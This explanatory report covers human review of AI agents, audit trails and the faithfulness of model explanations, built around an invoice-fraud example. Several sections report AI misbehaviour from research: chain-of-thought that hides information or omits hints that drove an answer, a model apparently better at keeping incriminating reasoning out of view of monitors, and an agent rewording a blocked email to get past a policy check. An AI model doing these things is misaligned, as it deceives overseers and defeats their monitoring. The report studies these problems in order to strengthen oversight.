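One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read. The shortcuts are riskiest when the reviewer relies on evidence from the agent. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same wrong assumption in both.

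The developers also had trouble understanding code they had not written, and had to review all of it again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. The interviews record how experienced users say they work, but do not measure how many errors they miss.

### Right answers from wrong methods

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, set out what a person needs in order to supervise an agent. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine research tasks. They name four conditions, which apply to the invoice clerk as follows:

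- Knowledge: the clerk knows what the agent can and cannot do, for example that it does not compare bank accounts.
- Observation: the clerk can see the account on the invoice beside the account on file.
- Control: the clerk can restrict the agent, for example by requiring approval for every new account.
- Intervention: the clerk can stop a payment before it goes to the bank.

Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they studied focus on letting users intervene, because a confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Without that account, a clerk may not be able to tell when to press the button, which makes it of little use.

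They also describe three oversight practices. Steering means setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. Real-time monitoring means watching it and stepping in while it works. Post-hoc auditing means reconstructing afterwards what it did, which can be slow. In one test they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read.

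Checking an agent's final answer may not be enough to catch its errors. In one case, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's permitted margin and passed. The scientists found the error only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

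An invoice agent could make a similar mistake by comparing each invoice's bank account with the one on the supplier's previous invoice instead of the one in the company's records. It would pay correctly until a fraudster sent two forged invoices in a row, because the second would match the first. Until then, a clerk who checked only whether payments had reached the right supplier would find nothing wrong.

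The laboratory also had a quick check that did not need a full log. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so a researcher could plot the positions of two leg tips and see whether one line rose as the other fell. If not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot would not reveal an error that shifted every label by one video frame. Quick checks like this catch the errors their designers thought of, and the fieldwork does not measure what share of all errors that is.

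### Measuring the reviewers

A company can test its own reviewers. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), version 1.5 of Singapore's framework suggests monitoring override rates and response times to guard against automation bias. Both figures are easy to collect but can be misleading.

Suppose clerks review 1,000 invoices, of which 10 are wrong. The table compares four imaginary reviewers.

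| Reviewer | Invoices rejected | Errors caught | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% |
| Rejects 10 at random | 10 | 0.1 on average | 1% | 1% on average |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects anything unfamiliar | 50 | 3 | 5% | 30% |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, and the reviewer with the highest override rate misses seven out of ten errors. An override rate of exactly zero over thousands of cases is a warning sign unless the agent is almost perfect. Any other override rate means little without the agent's error rate. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This could reflect rubber-stamping or a good system, depending on how often the recommendations were wrong.

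Response times are more useful for finding reviews that were too quick to be genuine than for confirming careful ones. A clerk who approves a £14,000 payment in four seconds has not compared two bank accounts and an order, but one who takes longer may have been on the phone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer for more complex cases. They also suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

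A company can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the agent's work. Airport security does something similar. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly people respond, as long as the tests harm nobody.

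If clerks reject 30 of 100 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 30%. That estimate could be off by chance, so the company also needs a range. The table gives the 95% interval for a 30% catch rate at different sample sizes.

| Errors planted | Errors rejected | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 30% | 26% to 35% |

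At two planted errors a day, the company would need ten working weeks to reach 100. It could then use the measured catch rate instead of a guess in its rule for when a review is worth its cost. If reviewers caught 30% of errors, reviewing an ordinary invoice would be worth the cost above about £670, compared with £400 if they caught 50%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real forgeries, or if clerks know that a test is under way. The payment system must block every planted invoice, so that none is paid if a clerk approves it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure. Clerks with a target override rate could meet it by rejecting good invoices. Using the results to change the screen or the workload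 seems safer than using them to rank the clerks.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Clerks could look up and record a supplier's bank account before the screen shows the agent's proposal. The EDPS says that making an initial judgement before seeing an AI system's can reduce automation bias, and gives radiologists as an example. Xu and colleagues provide indirect support, because their participants fixed on the first of the model's two suggestions even when the second was correct. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the professionals stated their general preferences before seeing any advice, and the biased system still influenced them. But they did not judge each pair of applicants first, so the experiment did not really test this approach. Judging first also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance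 on AI.

**Rotation and practice.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, moving people between tasks, and regular work without AI. The EDPS checklist adds a maximum workload per shift. The evidence for these measures comes from general research into fatigue and skill, and neither source includes an estimate of how much they raise the catch rate of people who review agents. The invoice company could test this by comparing the share of planted errors that clerks catch in the first and last hours of a shift. It could also have each clerk process some invoices by hand every month to preserve the skills needed if the agent had to be switched off.

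According to the EDPS, research has shown that experiencing a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. A clerk would therefore learn more from reviewing ten forged invoices that the agent had accepted than from a general warning about AI. Training should also cover when to override a system. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for guidance on this.

The evidence on whether reviewers need time and authority comes mostly from failures. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from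 welfare recipients, staff processed many debt notices without proper review because management set volume targets. These cases show that reviews can fail when reviewers lack time or authority, but they don't show that providing both is enough.

The EDPS checklist recommends that reviewers be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Passi and Singh advise companies to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or require it to repeat a task. At the invoice company, the payments manager should not set a daily approval target that clerks can meet only by skipping the checks.

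The EDPS also recommends that two people check important decisions, either one after the other or separately. If two clerks each catch 30% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 51%. If both use a screen that hides the changed bank account, they will tend to miss the same forgeries, and the second clerk adds little. Xu and colleagues found a modest benefit from independent judgements. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time, and majority votes were right 49.9% of the time.

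None of these remedies can make a bad agent safe to use. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until it is fixed.

### The case for imperfect review

Supporters of human review can reply that it can be useful without catching most errors. It may deter misuse, since an employee tempted to have the agent pay a friend knows that a colleague might check the payment. It also works better against repeated attacks than against single ones. If a clerk has a 30% chance of catching each forged invoice, independently of the others, a fraudster who submits twenty has less than one chance in a thousand of getting them all through. Once the clerk catches one, the company can search for the rest.

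The calculation fails if the clerk misses every forgery for the same reason, which is likely when the screen leaves out the information needed to spot them. Deterrence also depends on the wrongdoer knowing about the review. An employee probably knows, but an outside fraudster may not, or may learn the £10,000 limit and stay below it.

The other part of the reply is that people affected by a decision need someone to appeal to. This is a strong argument for having someone who can explain and reverse decisions, but that person need not have approved each one in advance. The company could let the agent pay small invoices alone and still give suppliers a named contact who can correct mistakes. Appeals can also reveal errors that reviewers miss. The clerk approved the forged £14,000 invoice, and the company discovered the fraud only when the real supplier asked for its money.

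Appeals catch an error only when the person affected notices it and has a reason to complain. A supplier that receives the same payment twice may keep quiet, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that an agent misread their application. The EDPS checklist therefore combines accessible appeals with regular audits of a sample of favourable and unfavourable decisions.

Weak review does the most harm when managers mistake it for strong review. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less because they expect people to catch its faults. The clerk can then become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure that better testing would have prevented. If clerks catch 30% of planted forgeries, the finance director should assume, when setting the agent's limits, that 70% of the real forgeries that reach them will be paid.

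## What can be explained about an agent's decision

A clerk who knows why an agent proposed a payment might catch more forged invoices. People use the word "explanation" for at least five things: a ranking of the inputs that most affected a score, a change that would have altered the result, the sources the agent relied on, a rationale written by the model, and the audit trail. A vendor that advertises explainable AI may supply only one of them.

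None of the five proves that a decision was right. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. Similarly, explaining why the agent proposed to pay £14,000 does not show that the invoice is genuine.

### The inputs that weighed most

Fraud and credit models often turn a fixed list of inputs into a score, and a separate program can estimate how much each input contributed. A popular method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change an input makes to the score when the inputs are added one at a time in every possible order.

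Suppose a fraud model gives an average invoice a score of 5 out of 100. It gives 35 to an invoice with a new bank account, 15 to one with an unusually large amount, and 65 to one with both. The new account adds 30 points if it is counted first and 50 if it is counted second, so its contribution averages 40. The large amount adds 10 or 30, so its contribution averages 20. Added to the starting 5, these contributions give the score of 65.

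Programs that rank a model's inputs by importance usually test only a sample of input combinations, because even twenty inputs have over a million. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs may therefore produce different top-ranked inputs. A ranking can also distract from the model's prediction. In one of Martens and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a judge rejects a plea agreement because the ranking lists the defendant's criminal record and unstable job, although the model predicted a low risk of reoffending.

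For the forged invoice, the ranking might include the order number, the amount and the supplier's payment history. It could not include a mismatch between bank accounts if the model never received the account on file. The method also suits a fixed list of inputs, whereas an agent chooses what to read. The company could use it to explain a fraud score that the agent looks up, but could not easily use it to explain everything the agent did.

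### A change that would have altered the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra $200 of income for a rejected borrower. To find one, a program edits the inputs and reruns the model until the result changes. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by making the same change and rerunning the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses this kind of check in an AI agent that explains another model's behaviour. The agent tests each doubtful claim with up to three runs of that model and gives the results priority over less reliable evidence.

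A true counterfactual can still mislead, because there are often several for the same decision. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a smaller loan would together have secured approval, but doesn't mention that being male would have been enough on its own.

To explain the agent's decision on the forged invoice, engineers could replace the bank account on it with a random one and run it repeatedly through a test copy of the agent that cannot move money. If the copy still proposes payment every time, the account probably did not influence the decision. The company should not tell the sender every change that would have altered the outcome, though, because the sender would learn that a £10,000 invoice would not have gone to the clerk.

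### The sources the agent relied on

The agent can cite the documents behind its proposal, or the system can list every document the agent opened. The system's list is more reliable, because a language model can cite a document it never opened. But the list does not show which documents affected the decision.

A source can also be genuine but out of date. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires using a client's policies and past answers. According to IMDA, the agent gave inaccurate answers during early development when it used expired documents or an old questionnaire based on them. The developers then recorded each document's version and expiry date so that the agent would use only current documents.

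For the forged invoice, the list would include the invoice and the purchase order but not the supplier's record. A clerk could see from the list in seconds that the bank account came only from the invoice.

### The model's own rationale

The agent's language model can also write a rationale, such as "The order number and amount match, so I recommend payment." According to IMDA, Workday's recruiting agent gives a rationale with each recommendation, covering the data it considered, the key factors and any uncertainties. A rationale is easy to produce and read, but it can be inaccurate. For the forged invoice, the model might write that the agent had verified the supplier's details when it had checked only the name.

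Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers may hide the full text, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models.

One reason a rationale may be unfaithful, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), is that language models lack access to the processes that generate their output. Asking for reasons can also change the decision. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful:

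- The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it. Researchers test for this by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it.
- The model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers alter the text and see whether performance suffers.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Researchers paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

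### Tests with planted hints

In the 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). Unfaithful reasoning was also longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

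Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The average was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. These rates depend partly on how researchers judge whether a model acknowledged a hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

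A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission, though final answers are usually shorter and leave out many things. Either way, a clerk who sees only the answer would often miss what influenced it. For example, if a forged invoice carried a note that the finance director had already approved it, the agent might rely on the note but give the matching order number as its reason.

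*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions, without artificial planted hints. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Evidence that rationales are useful

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests become less informative as models stop falling for the hints. They tested whether an explanation helps others predict what a model will do. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

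(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanation removed. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations from other models that gave the same answer. This is some evidence that models do have limited knowledge of how they decide.

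Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

These questions had only two possible answers, and the models had no clear incentive to hide their reasons. An agent's work is usually more complicated. In *TriEx* (2026), a study of AI agents playing a card game, most explanations of simple early decisions were faithful, but after-the-fact justification became much more common once the game grew more complex. A rationale is therefore somewhat informative on average, but the clerk cannot tell from reading it whether it is misleading.

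Newer models are not consistently easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, although much of the evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also finds its newest model harder to monitor, while Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning are improving in its more powerful models. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so a deployer cannot look up how far to trust a model's rationale.

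Visible reasoning may also fail to help anyone catch errors. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that developers need separate evidence that reasoning is visible, that it is faithful, and that a monitor can use it to detect a problem. A vendor that displays its agent's reasoning has provided only the first kind of evidence.

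### What an audit trail must hold

Software can record an agent's actions as they happen, without relying on the model's account of them. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, hold that the record must let an auditor establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible, and that the auditor must be able to trust the record. For the forged invoice, it would need roughly these entries:

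| Record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Invoice agent, copy 3 | Separates its actions from those of staff and other agents |
| Person it acted for | Payments manager, with the limits of that authority | Shows who authorised the work |
| Versions | Model, instructions and payment tool in use that day | Lets engineers rebuild the setup |
| Data read | The invoice and order as they stood at the time | Shows what the agent could have known |
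| Tool calls | Each search and payment request, with inputs and results | Shows what the agent did |
| Rules and approvals | The £10,000 rule, the clerk's name, the time, and what the screen showed | Shows whether the checkpoint worked |

A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, even if the system logs many events. If a company requires a phone call before paying a new account but its log has no field for the call, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent's payments complied.

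The record should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked around the rule. If the log shows no search of the supplier's record, the auditor also cannot tell whether the agent never searched or the system failed to log the search.

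An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. One safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. According to IMDA, Terminal 3 records every step of its payroll agent, including blocked actions, in a tamper-evident log. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

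Even a complete audit trail shows what the agent did but not why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also logging the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. That text is worth keeping, but even when it is stored securely, it may not reflect how the agent actually reached its decision. Detailed logs also contain bank details and applicants' personal data, so companies have to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

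### What breaks the audit trail

Agents often work under someone else's identity. If the invoice agent used the clerk's login, the records would show the clerk both proposing and approving the £14,000 payment. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey for the Cloud Security Alliance, found that 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% use shared service accounts, and 68% could not very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells identity management for agents, so it benefits from these findings.

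Tying an agent's actions to a person's authority is still partly unsolved. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, requested public comment on how to do this and how to make agents' logs tamper-proof.

A vendor's log may also leave out details, for example by showing that the agent called the supplier database but not which supplier it searched for or what result it got. The company can fill part of this gap by recording the traffic between agents and its own systems. IMDA suggests doing this, for example, where they connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link agents to tools. These records would include the agent's requests and the replies, but not what the vendor's software did with them.

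When several agents work together, one may summarise another's work and lose the details. If a coordinating agent's log contains only "the agent decided to pay", nobody can tell whether the paying agent made that decision or followed an instruction from the matching agent. *SARC* (2026) recommends that the coordinator's record include who requested each action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, under whose authority, and which rules the system checked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that each running copy of an agent needs its own identifier, because identical copies are impossible to tell apart without one.

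### Why running the agent again may give a different answer

Engineers may not be able to explain a decision by giving the agent the same invoice again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent may search for different documents the second time. Developers can reduce the randomness, but small differences in calculation can still change a choice. An exact repeat becomes less likely as the number of steps grows. An agent with a 98% chance of repeating each of 20 independent choices has a 67% chance of repeating them all.

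The circumstances may also have changed. By the time the real supplier complains, the order may be marked as paid, someone may have corrected the supplier's record, and the vendor may have updated the model. To reproduce the original conditions, engineers need the saved versions and data from the audit trail, and must give the agent the original tool results instead of live ones.

Repeated runs can still measure how often a fault occurs, though they can't prove what happened in the original run. If the agent proposes to pay the forged invoice in 95 of 100 runs, its process is defective. If it does so in 2 of 100, the original payment was probably a rare error.

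### Who needs which explanation

| Who asks | Their question | Most useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Should I approve this payment? | Sources, with missing or conflicting ones at the top |
| Customer or applicant | Why did I get this result, and what can I do? | A change that would have altered it |
| Auditor | Did the company follow its own rules? | Audit trail |
| Engineer | What went wrong, and will it happen again? | Audit trail, then repeated runs with changed inputs |
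| Regulator | Is the system lawful, and who is accountable? | Audit trail, and tests with changed inputs across many cases |

Unlike other customers, the unpaid supplier has little use for a counterfactual, which explains what change would have led to a different decision, because changing its invoice would not have helped. It needs a short account of the fraud, drawn from the audit trail, and a payment date. A counterfactual is more useful to a rejected job applicant, and EU law may entitle them to some explanation.

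The ranking of inputs is mainly for engineers and regulators testing a scoring model. The rationale is most useful as a list of claims to check. If it includes the claim that the agent verified the supplier's details, a clerk can look for the supplier's record among the sources, and an engineer can search for the tool call.

### Whether explanations do harm

Martens and colleagues argue that a poor explanation can be worse than none. Explanations can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, too complex, too revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. According to the paper, these faults can lead to:

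- wrong decisions
- rejection of useful AI systems
- breaches of privacy
- leaks of trade secrets
- manipulation
- unfair treatment
- wasted money.

Trade secrets matter most for a company fighting fraud. In one example, a card company explains that it flagged a payment because the amount was round, and fraudsters stop using round amounts. The invoice company would face the same risk if it told an unknown sender that the bank account did not match its records, because a fraudster could then try to get the records changed before sending another invoice. The company should explain the rejection only to the supplier's known contact.

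In one example of waste, a card company spends $1 million a day explaining all 100 million of its daily decisions at one cent each, although few customers want to know why a payment went through. To avoid similar waste, an invoice agent could store its records for every payment and produce a readable explanation only when someone asks.

Cherry-picking is harder to prevent because every explanation the company offers may be true. A carmaker could blame a crash on poor road conditions and omit that the car braked late. These cases are hypothetical, so they show how explanations can cause harm but not how often they do.

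One reply is that the harms come from bad explanations, or from letting an interested party choose among good ones. Withholding explanations would leave the biased credit model in place and make its bias harder to find. An independent auditor who can run the model could test for bias by changing the applicant's gender, without relying on the bank's choice of explanation. Martens and colleagues accept much of this. They call explainable AI vital, object to its indiscriminate use, and support making developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance.

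Mayne and colleagues' results also support the reply, since explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. But an average improvement gives little protection to a clerk deciding whether to approve a single £14,000 payment on an invoice written by a fraudster.

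## Whether human oversight can stand in for explanations

A clerk cannot tell from reading an agent's rationale whether it is misleading, so a company might do without explanations and spend the money on more careful review. Many experts object that reviewers cannot do their job without knowing the agent's reasons. Researchers can address part of this disagreement by measuring whether explanations help people catch errors, but it is also about what a company owes the people its decisions affect.

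### A panel of experts

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of 30 AI experts whether they agreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M argues that effective oversight relies on explainability. Sameer Gupta of the Singaporean bank DBS warns that people who cannot see how a system reaches its conclusions become "a rubber stamp". Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute adds that an overseer who doesn't understand a system will have more trouble adjusting it.

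Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology group e& says that explanations let people understand and challenge automated decisions about them, which he considers a matter of fairness and due process. On this view, a lender owes a rejected borrower an explanation even if a reviewer checked the decision perfectly.

Some panelists doubt that explanations are always available. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management calls AI explainability "a fallacy" because, she says, AI reasoning systems are now about as complex as the human brain. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki thinks many modern systems are too complex for anyone to describe their behaviour clearly. Škopac rejects the idea that oversight removes the need for explanations, but accepts that explanations are sometimes impossible and that companies must then rely on strong oversight and expert knowledge.

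MIT Sloan Management Review also warns that stressing explainability where it is limited in practice can create a "false sense of control". Another panelist, Chow, gives a similar warning about oversight without explainability. Both warnings can be right, since a bad explanation may reassure managers as easily as a token review does.

The statement depends largely on the word "effective". If the clerk at the invoice company already caught nearly every forgery, explanations could add little to the review, and the reason to provide them would be what the company owes suppliers. If the clerk catches few, the company needs to know whether explanations would help the clerk catch more.

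### Recommendations with and without reasons

Researchers from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT tested this in a real competition. MIT Solve, a platform that supports social ventures, had invited proposals for improving global health equity. 228 people screened 48 of the proposals to decide which met the minimum standard for the next round. The screeners were 72 experts (staff, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve) and 156 members of a wider community. Some criteria were objective, so a screener could check them against the application, while others called for judgement.

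OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended whether to pass or fail each proposal. The researchers compared three conditions: no AI advice, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale. They randomly assigned each screener to two of the conditions, and the screeners made 3,002 decisions.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues came to view rationales less favourably over successive versions of their work. The first version was *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024), followed by a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). Wright (2026) quotes from the newest version in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

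| Version | Effect of AI advice | What the rationale added |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal | They followed the AI 12 points more often on subjective criteria, with no significant difference on objective ones |
| 2025 | Screeners were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, and made better decisions than people without it | More agreement but no better decisions |
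| 2026 | The recommendation alone improved decisions | More agreement, no improvement in decisions, and fewer correct overrides |

According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology consultancy Okoone's summary of the newest version, a decision counted as correct if it matched the view of four human experts. The summary reports that screeners without AI advice agreed with GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time, while those with either kind of advice agreed about 75%. Most of the influence therefore came from the recommendation itself.

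The rationale mattered most when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Screeners who read its reasons were more willing to reject a proposal, so they let through fewer weak ones but turned down substantially more that the experts wanted to advance. The researchers call it a "productive override" when a screener rightly goes against the AI's advice. According to Wright, they conclude that rationales suppress such overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

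In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, a rationale did not lead to better decisions than a bare recommendation. The versions differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI, so the experiment is weaker evidence on that second comparison. It also judged decisions against the opinion of four experts, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

One result in the 2024 version favours rationales. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the page overrode the recommendation more often, particularly if they were shown a rationale. Perhaps the reasons gave careful readers something to check, but screeners who already doubted the advice may also have clicked more.

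The result does not apply directly to the invoice clerk. When a forged invoice fools the agent, the clerk receives a recommendation to pay, and in the 2024 version the rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal. A recommendation to hold a payment is closer to the case where rationales had a strong effect. The researchers suggest that explanations could be useful in fraud detection, where a company may want cautious reviewers. The invoice company could therefore have the agent explain its reasons when it suspects fraud, and show the clerk only the relevant records when the agent recommends payment.

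### When checking the explanation is easy

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments in which Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues compared several kinds of AI support on two tasks. On visual puzzles, where people choose the shape that completes a pattern, participants who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw only the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right corrected 37.5%.

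The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox" but dropped the phrase when they revised the paper in August 2026. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between groups in correcting mistakes fell just short of statistical significance.

Another test, with 27 people, measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. Participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

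The explanations worked much better on questions from the American law school admission test. Eighty people answered ten questions each with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, above the AI's own accuracy. The people who read explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 35.0% for people who saw probabilities.

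One plausible reason is that a reader can check a claim about an argument against the passage. To check a verbal description of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes, which is about as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues caution that the model and the style of explanation also differed between the tasks.

In 2023, after five studies in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and participants simply accepted the AI's answer.

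A clerk at the invoice company could confirm a reported mismatch between two bank accounts in seconds. If the agent instead reported that the invoice was consistent with the supplier's history, the clerk would have little reason to look further, because checking that would take as long as reviewing the invoice from scratch.

### Evidence beside the explanation

A company can also show reviewers the source documents and let them judge for themselves. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared such documents with written explanations. The researchers recruited 208 people online to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, had already judged each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage.

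One group of participants also read the model's reasons for its verdict. Another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a control group got no explanation. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen and had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Group | Used correct AI verdicts | Used wrong AI verdicts | Opened all the documents |
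|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. People with explanations were much less likely to open every document, but they were not clearly worse at spotting wrong verdicts. Some participants wrote that errors in the explanations alerted them to errors in the AI's logic.

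Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In early trials without a time limit, people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to it. People who have time to read the evidence may have little use for the agent's reasons.

The experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions, because every group had them. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, so participants had far more reason to keep opening files than a clerk who sees one bad invoice in a hundred. The company should therefore not expect its clerks to be as thorough.

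The design of Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests putting the records on the approval screen. Documents opened beside the claim, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

A small study of hospital rosters, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), gives further reason to think that people read explanations instead of the evidence. Participants said they valued explanations of an AI's advice, but having them did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted. Eye tracking showed that, with explanations, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging.

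### Reviewers who avoid explanations

An explanation also doesn't help a reviewer who chooses not to read it. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They were advised by a model that predicted only the risk of default. The trial's registration calls it a "Black-Box AI", and it was a different kind of system from the language models in the other experiments. Only some participants' pay depended on whether borrowers repaid.

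When explanations revealed that the model penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it, even though its recommendation was more profitable. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this avoidance as wilful ignorance. It faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial or the borrowers' demographic details were hidden.

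Chan also found in a second experiment that people undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions. They failed to think through how an explanation would combine with what they already knew. Self-interest is therefore only part of the reason people pass up useful explanations.

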